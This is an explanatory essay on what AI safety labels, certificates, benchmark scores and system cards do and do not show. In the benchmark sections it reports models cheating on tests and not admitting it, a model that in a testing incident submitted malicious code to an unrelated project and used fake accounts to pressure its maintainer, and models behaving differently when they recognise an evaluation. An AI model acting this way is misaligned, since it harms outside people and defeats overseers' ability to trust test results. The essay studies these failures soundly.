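Governments have also dropped the word "safety" from some names. In early 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that year the American government replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name of the international summits changed too, from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026.

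In Britain, the new name did come with a narrower job. In 2024, the institute's published list of safety concerns included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. When the government announced the change, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who had relied on the institute to look for discrimination had good reason to take notice.

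Seth and Sankarapu treat the new names as signs of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks before release, though they add that each change had its own cause. They also report that the British institute gained more access to unreleased models over the same period. The American institute had testing agreements with two companies in 2024 and has since added three more. The number of agreements doesn't show how thorough the tests were, but the increase doesn't fit a simple retreat from checking.

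An institute's name is a fair guide to what politicians want to emphasise. Outsiders can judge its work better by looking at which models it tests, how long it tests them, and how much of the results it publishes.

### What certificates and test kits cover

A certificate ought to be more precise than a word, because it refers to written requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. To get a certificate, a company shows an auditor that it has, for example, assigned responsibility for AI, assessed the risks and effects of its systems, carried out internal audits and corrected the problems it found. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

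The certificate covers how the organisation works and does not include a score for any model. Suppose a certified company finds that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of tests. If it records the finding, assesses the risk under its own procedure and has the right manager approve the release, it may meet the standard. Another company might skip the paperwork and release a chatbot that gives such advice in 0.1% of tests. The auditor would object to the second company, although its chatbot did better in the tests.

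Good management still matters, because a company that records its problems is more likely to fix them, and an auditor can check records more easily than the behaviour of a model that changes every few weeks. Buyers should also read the certificate's scope, which may cover only some of a company's products or offices. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* calls for more work on certifications that go beyond an organisation's management system, which would give most buyers more of the information they want.

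Singapore's AI Verify examines the product more directly. The government launched it in 2022 as a set of tests and questions based on 11 principles. For fairness, robustness and explainability, a company can run software on its model and get measurements. It might learn that a loan model turns down qualified women more often than qualified men. For the other principles, the company answers questions about its processes and attaches evidence. The first version was for models that classify or predict, and Singapore later added tools for testing chatbots.

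AI Verify sets no pass mark, and its makers state that it does not guarantee a system is free of risk or bias. Companies can run the tests themselves, so a customer may be reading results that no outsider has confirmed. Seth and Sankarapu still rated AI Verify the best of the seven laws and policies they examined closely, because outsiders can already check some of the claims it covers, such as those about bias. AI Verify cannot rule out that a model is deceiving its testers or has a hidden objective.

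### Trust for the right reason

Surveys often find that people trust a system more once it has a label, but increased trust alone doesn't make the label good. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi and colleagues distinguished warranted from unwarranted trust. In their account, people trust an AI system when they expect it to keep to some agreement, such as giving accurate diagnoses. Their trust is warranted if it results from the system's actual ability to keep that agreement.

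If a patient trusts a diagnostic system because of its attractive logo, that trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent, because the patient would have trusted a bad system with the same logo. One way to test a label, then, is to make the system worse and see whether people's trust falls. The label fails if it stays in place and people trust the system as much as before.

Pfeuffer (2026) argues that people's perception of an AI system's trustworthiness may not match how trustworthy it is, or even what the available information would justify. Most experiments on labels measure only people's perception.

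### Experiments with AI labels

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent chose one everyday use of AI, such as recommending music, and one with more at stake, such as diagnosing an illness. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI, learned about a certification label, and then rated the AI again, assuming it had the label.

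For the high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58, and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. For everyday uses, where people were more trusting to begin with, trust rose by about 7 points and willingness to use by about 5. Four in five said they would rather use an AI with a label than one without, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

The design probably exaggerated the effect. The same people gave both ratings, with an explanation of the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No separate group gave two ratings without hearing about a label, so it is unclear how much the ratings would have changed anyway. The AI systems were also imaginary, so the survey cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted.

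The label was a real one that the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, had developed for digital services in general. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". An organisation that passes an independent audit may use the label for three years, with two further audits in that time. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. Several interviewees noticed that the label left out accuracy, and some feared that it could lead to "blind trust".

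Interviewees also misread some of the label's wording. Eleven of the 12 understood "security" roughly as the label's makers did, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. A person can therefore trust a labelled system more because of a criterion they have misread.

Later research is mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), published in Psychology & Marketing, concludes that certification labels lead more people to adopt AI by increasing their trust. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on certificates for automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. The paper also describes a possible tipping point, where a label helps when people doubt a system but adds nothing once they trust it enough. That would fit the Swiss survey, in which the label helped most with the uses people trusted least.

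People also care who issues a label. Scharowski's interviewees wanted certifiers with no financial ties to the company. In other interviews, reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person found a label convincing because professionals had approved the system, while another thought that users should do the certifying. How much a label increases trust may depend more on how well known the certifier is than on the quality of its audits.

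People's statements about a system are also a weak guide to how much they rely on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the opposite kind of label, a warning, on 2,610 people who interacted with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to tell people what they want to hear. One group saw no label, a second saw a plain notice that they were dealing with AI, a third saw a warning that the system was sycophantic, and a fourth saw a stronger warning that also described the effects sycophancy could have.

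The plain notice made no measurable difference. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the system's morals and performance, and made them a little less likely to want to use it again, but the largest of these effects was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings had even less effect on how far the system's advice swayed people, so reading that a chatbot flatters its users can apparently lower someone's trust in it without making its advice much less persuasive.

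Labels can work better when they give a specific, true fact when people are choosing, as the accuracy figures did in Erlei and colleagues' market experiment. In a real market, a certifier has to verify such facts, and certifiers have their own interests.

### How a lax seal attracts the wrong applicants

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified their handling of personal data. Buyers could not see what a site would do with an email address or what else it would install alongside a free screensaver, and they now have much the same problem with AI. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a way to examine what sites did.

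SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board included Edelman, ran software that visited websites automatically. It gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's list of members.

By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among sites without one. The difference persisted when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial. It also persisted among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

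By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year. A famous, honest shop would gain only $5,000 in extra sales from it, because customers already trust the shop, so it doesn't apply. An honest but unknown shop would gain $20,000, and a site that plans to sell its customers' addresses would gain $50,000. If the certifier barely checks, the unknown shop and the dishonest site both get the seal. If the certifier catches nine in ten dishonest applicants, the dishonest site can expect to gain only $5,000, which is less than the seal costs, so it doesn't apply.

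TRUSTe had little reason to be strict in the short run, because the sites it certified paid its fees. It relied heavily on applicants' own accounts of their practices. By one report, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to learn that TRUSTe's seal meant little, and that others never learned. TRUSTe's first members included respected companies, and later applicants benefited from the reputation those companies had given the seal. The share of untrustworthy sites rose from zero among the first 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of more than 1,500 members in January 2006. Edelman had only recent ratings, so he had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour since joining.

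TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Both sides could be right, since a bad site may improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe could also object that SiteAdvisor had tested for things the seal didn't cover. For example, a site that sent hundreds of emails a week could meet TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, much as a reader may take "red-teamed" to mean "safe".

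AI certificates share some of these conditions. They are mostly voluntary, the applicant usually pays, and buyers can't easily see how the product behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 has some protection that TRUSTe lacked, because accreditation bodies supervise many of the certifiers and an auditor examines evidence instead of just accepting the applicant's account. Researchers could find out whether that is enough as Edelman did, by testing certified systems against uncertified ones. This would be harder than Edelman's count of junk mail, since they would first have to agree on which harms to measure.

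Edelman also studied a stricter seal, BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail and required a site to belong to its local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the average rate for other sites. With numbers that small, the difference could have been due to chance. The checks were also slow, and applicants faced a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote the study, and it then closed the programme to new applicants.

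## Safety test scores as public claims

Unlike most certificates, a test score gives a buyer information about how the model behaved. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models and mark in the same way. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 requests for help with crimes. Testers send each request to a model, and a grader marks the reply as a refusal or as help. A model that refuses 475 times scores 95%.

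The benchmark's makers have to decide, for instance, whether a reply that refuses and then gives half the instructions counts as a refusal. They also choose the grader, which may be an answer key, a panel of people or another AI model. With 500 requests, a score of 95% could easily be 2 points too high or too low by chance, so a competitor with 96% has not clearly done better.

A model can also score well by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, that is, to pursue a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so a tester who checks only the final answer may mistake cheating for success.

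A reader who concludes that a model is safe because it scored 95% on a safety test has to assume that the test items represent the harm in question, that the score reflects safety rather than general ability, and that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even when the other two are right.

### Do the items represent the harm?

A high score on a benchmark of short English requests is weak evidence that a model will refuse to assist a fraud that unfolds over 20 messages in Tagalog. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that popular safety datasets depend heavily on obviously harmful wording that real attackers would rarely use. A high score on such a dataset may mainly show that a model refuses requests containing alarming words.

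People with bad intentions may also keep trying after a refusal, and a test that sends each request only once will miss this. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The systems' safeguards activated but did not stop the testers from getting information that could assist an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November.

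### Does the score track safety or general ability?

More capable models do better on most tests, including many labeled as safety tests. In an invented example, a company makes four versions of a model and gives each a quiz about dangerous situations, such as which household chemicals are unsafe to mix.

| Version | General exam | "Safety" quiz | Harmful requests it carries out | New safety work |
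|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52% | 61% | 12% | None |
| Medium | 68% | 78% | 12% | None |
| Medium, retrained | 67% | 79% | 3% | Six months |
| Large | 84% | 91% | 12% | None |

The large version of the model scores 30 points higher than the small one on the safety quiz because it is better at chemistry. It is just as likely to help a criminal, and nobody did any safety work on it, but the company could truthfully advertise its best safety score ever. Six months of real safety work cut the number of harmful requests the model helped with by three-quarters but raised the quiz score by only one point.

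Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem was in *Safetywashing*. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the results on each to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models. Among 26 chat models, this sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in results, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. They used each model's sum as its capability score, which ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

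Next they ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 100% means that the orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. In the invented table, the general exam and the quiz put the versions in the same order except that the two medium versions swap places. Σd² is therefore 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

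Several real benchmarks came out close to that figure.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
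| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA, which look out of place in a list of safety tests, to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

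For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models much as another capability test would have. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. Where the correlation was negative, more capable models tended to do worse, so a company could not have improved those scores just by training a bigger model.

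ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records how a model behaves when a game rewards wrongdoing. Ren and colleagues thought this difference might explain why the two benchmarks gave such different results, but they warned against trusting such distinctions without measurement.

The correlations also appear among base models, which companies have not yet trained to act as assistants. Among 27 of them, the correlation was 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, and some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. These results count against the explanation that the correlations arise because the companies with the biggest models also do the most safety work.

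The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose model A answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while model B answers 90% correctly and always states 100%. A is well calibrated and B is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and B gets 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. B scores better despite its overconfidence because it answers more questions correctly. Among the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores but only 20.1% for a measure that compares confidence with accuracy directly.

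Companies can also report the wrong part of a good benchmark. An ambiguous BBQ question might mention a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old and ask which of them forgot a password, when the right answer is that the text doesn't say. Another set of BBQ questions supplies the missing fact, so the model mainly has to read carefully, and the correlation with capability rises to 76.8%. BBQ includes that set for comparison, but Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on it as a safety measure. The score has some relevance to safety, since a model that let a stereotype override the stated fact would score lower, but a model could also score higher just by reading better.

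Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also recommended that developers avoid highly correlated benchmarks when reporting on safety. They did not claim that a low correlation makes a benchmark good; scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing.

There is a reasonable case against treating ability and safety as separate, since a model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses will hurt fewer patients, whether or not anyone calls that safety work. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer accidents, but point out that they can also do more harm in the wrong hands. Some alignment researchers also argue that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not, so alignment needs attention even if current scores rise with ability. Ren and colleagues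 reply that, if so, current benchmarks fail to measure the problem.

Those correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Newer tests have looked more at what models do during long tasks, and in some of them the more capable models behaved worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) put eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. The rate was 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 7% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for its GPT-6 Astra. It was 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 60% for its more capable Mythos 5.

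Unlike the earlier correlation study, this one only reports rates for a handful of models. But the models' written reasoning suggests why more capable models might score worse. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason recorded there was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an email account. So a weak model can score well on safety because it isn't competent enough to do the damage. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

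### Does behaviour in the test carry over to use?

The 100 exercises followed a real incident. In July 2026 AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it search a simulated network for a hidden piece of data. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected to the test and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

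Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the exercise, with no internet connection, from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

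The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. Once the summary held about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Those answers would have earned full marks on a quiz about right and wrong. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

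Newer Anthropic models did much better in the 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. That may well be a real improvement. But the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test, a check on whether a model keeps to its limits, also came up far more often in the newer models' reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

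Test recognition could greatly distort a model's safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 5% of the tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 19%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate drops to 2%, although customers would still see misbehaviour in 20% of runs.

Testers could leave out the runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test, but they might miss runs in which the model recognises the test without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, although its reasoning had raised the idea in only 2% of runs. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Anthropic warned in a 2026 research post that a model may act differently when it recognises an evaluation, and took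 its main case studies from runs in which the model had not mentioned one.

A model that suspects its situation is simulated can also behave worse than it would in a real one. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet. This doesn't fully excuse the attacks, because a model can mistake a real situation for a simulation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

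XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' results. AISI's own report leaves both explanations open. In April 2026, AISI had found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, actively continued a sabotage attempt 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. It asked readers to interpret those results cautiously too, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

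### What scores are good for

Without scores, a buyer would have only verbal descriptions of a model's safety. Scores also allow comparisons that no developer could make from its own products alone. AISI gave all eight models the same 100 exercises, and the difference between Mythos 5 at 60% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7% is far too big to be chance. The difference between Opus 5 at 1% and Mythos 5.1 at 0.3% could be chance, because those scores come from roughly five attacks in 500 runs and one in 300. A comparison can be useful even when a test is too easy, as long as it is equally easy for every model, but it becomes unreliable when only some models recognise the test.

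A perfect score also supports only a limited claim. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is decent evidence that the rate is below 1% in exercises like these. It cannot rule out a rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks would see about 100 attacks. The calculation treats the runs as independent, which overstates the evidence because the model faced each of the 100 exercises three times.

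Safety test scores are most informative when they measure a narrow, well-specified property. Suppose a university wants to know whether a model favours men when it recommends students for scholarships. Staff can take 1,000 real applications, change only the applicant's gender, and count how often the recommendation changes. Because the applications are the university's own, they represent the harm it cares about. A more capable model has no obvious advantage on this test, and because the applications look like ordinary work, there is little to show the model that it is being tested. If the recommendation changes in four cases out of 1,000, the university knows roughly how much gender affects this model's recommendations on applications like its own, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

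## Model cards and system cards

A test score means little unless the reader knows which version of the model was tested, with which safeguards, and who graded the test. Developers publish such details in a document alongside the model. The older and shorter kind, the model card, describes a model and its proper uses. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model and the reasons for releasing it.

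### From two pages to 319

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- or two-page document to help people decide whether a model suited a particular job. The developer would state what the model was for, what people should not use it for, and how well it worked for different groups. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

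Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and they doubted that standard formats would soon prevent misleading cards.

Unlike a smile detector, which has one use, a general chatbot has thousands, and its behaviour depends on filters, usage rules and monitoring as well as on the model itself. OpenAI used the term "system card" for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and published a 60-page one for GPT-4 a year later. Someone choosing a smile detector could test it on their own photographs and compare the results with the model card. Someone reading a system card usually wants to understand why a company thought a release was acceptable, and seldom has anything of their own to compare it with.

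The documents have kept growing. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, runs to 319 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours. Most people will rely on the company's summary, which has less room for caveats. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

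OpenAI expanded on that limitation six days after publishing the card. Anthropic corrected mislabelled figures and a wrong test setting two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies list such changes at the front, where returning readers can find them. Journalists who wrote about these models on launch day were working from earlier versions.

### One claim, followed through a card

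Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are one model with two sets of safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic judges that the model has not reached a chemical and biological danger level called CB-2.

Anthropic briefly explained its levels in the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. CB-1 concerns existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. The claim is therefore about a whole team's chance of success, which nobody can test directly without helping to make a weapon.

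Anthropic relied partly on an exercise with human participants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen people worked with Mythos 5.2 on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another 16 on a problem about rare earths. Both problems were apparently harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders marked the teams' reports.

Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

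Anthropic gave more weight to the second group of results, which is reasonable because writing a plan quickly doesn't make it workable. It had reasoned the same way about Opus 5.5, which had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but objects that Anthropic never gives the number that would have changed it, so readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough. They can see that the figures are rising from one model to the next, but not how much further they would have to rise to change the decision.

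A fixed number would also have drawbacks. Graders differ in severity, and a harder problem would lower every score, so a company that promised to act at a score of 5 might end up acting only because the graders had changed. Anthropic could still say in advance roughly what kind of result would alarm it, and readers could hold it to that when the next card appears.

A reader can compare the figures with those in earlier cards, and the conclusion with the evidence given for it. A reader can also see that the 15 working days is an estimate of what people could have done without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams who actually worked without it. It is much harder to judge from scores alone whether the graders marked fairly. Rerunning the exercise would take dozens of participants and access to Mythos, which, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and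 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for. The public version has strong biology safeguards, so it would probably refuse some of the work the test is meant to measure.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. A full account of the most promising plan, with the graders' notes on how to improve it, would help a reader who intended harm.

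### A clear threshold with hidden evidence

Anthropic also watches for a numerical threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of its own research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with that decision.

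The Mythos 5.2 card includes a summary by METR (2026), the outside evaluator. METR worked unpaid, mainly through an API, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the card came out.

By then METR knew much more. From August to October it had studied benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and internal measurements from their training, and had interviewed Anthropic researchers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed very roughly 80% of the speedup to AI.

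Those figures fall on both sides of the threshold. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times, just under Anthropic's threshold. If progress had tripled, the figure would be 2.6. The comparison is loose, because METR was looking at well-specified tasks and Anthropic's threshold concerns development as a whole, but it shows how little readers can rely on the "not" in "not yet doubled".

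Readers cannot settle the matter for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which is a serious reason for a company that says it worries about a race. The redactions also protect trade secrets, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged.

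Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings during its alignment tests, and the Mythos 5.2 card reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape something the model did in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model behave better, the card's other alignment results are too flattering, but readers can't work out by how much.

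### How much developers fill in

Frontier companies write a tiny share of the world's model cards. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosts many more. Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied 32,111 of them in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Fewer than half the models they looked at had a card, but the ones that did accounted for about 90% of downloads.

The cards described how a model was made much more often than what was wrong with it. About 74% had something in the section on training, but only 17% had filled in the section on limitations, 15% the one on evaluation and 2% the one on environmental impact. Many of the developers were presumably students, hobbyists or small teams who may never have tested their models for anything beyond the task at hand, so an empty section can mean that nobody ran a test.

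Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads of those models tended to rise. The models hadn't changed, so the cards were acting as a signal. Some of the new users may have found the information they needed to use the model well, while others may only have been reassured that a card existed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best overall measure of what the big developers disclose. Academic researchers score each company on 100 questions, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the average scores.

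| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40 |

The fall in 2025 is partly due to more demanding questions and a different list of companies. But some companies' scores fell sharply, including Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

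*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that research of this kind measures whether a developer discloses a category of information. The ranking therefore doesn't show how safe each company's models are. A company could score full marks for disclosing a test that its model failed. IBM may also have less to lose by explaining how it builds its models, because it does not compete to build the most powerful ones.

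Stanford HAI also found that almost all the leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but few publish results on benchmarks for matters such as fairness and safety. Customers ask about capability first, and a company with a poor safety score can leave it out of the card.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

In spring 2025, three of the largest developers released important models with a late report, a thin one or none, all within three weeks.

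Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April and published a model card the same day. The card describes tests of whether the models could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, but it omits the scores without giving a reason. Meta also didn't publish a long technical paper, as it had for Llama 3. People could download Llama 4 and test it themselves, which gave outsiders a better chance of checking Meta's claims than they had with most of its competitors' models. However, Meta couldn't withdraw the downloaded models if those tests went badly.

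Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics called too thin, and a longer technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model.

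OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April and did not plan a system card. "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," a spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, later reported that GPT-4.1 misbehaved more often than the older GPT-4o after both were trained further on insecure computer code. In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page with safety scores for several models, including GPT-4.1. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

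Heidecke's argument is sensible. If every small update needed a 300-page report, companies would either release fewer improvements or write worse reports. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model, just as Google decided what counted as an experiment. An experimental model can have millions of users and can harm them just as much as a finished one.

The documents missing in April 2025 were better evidence about Google's and OpenAI's priorities than about their models. Both companies had people who could write a report, but they launched without waiting for one. A missing document is bad news only under certain conditions. The most important is that the company has a result to hide, and customers could not have known at the time whether that was the case. Both companies published safety results within about a month, which makes it unlikely that either was hiding a disastrous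 score.

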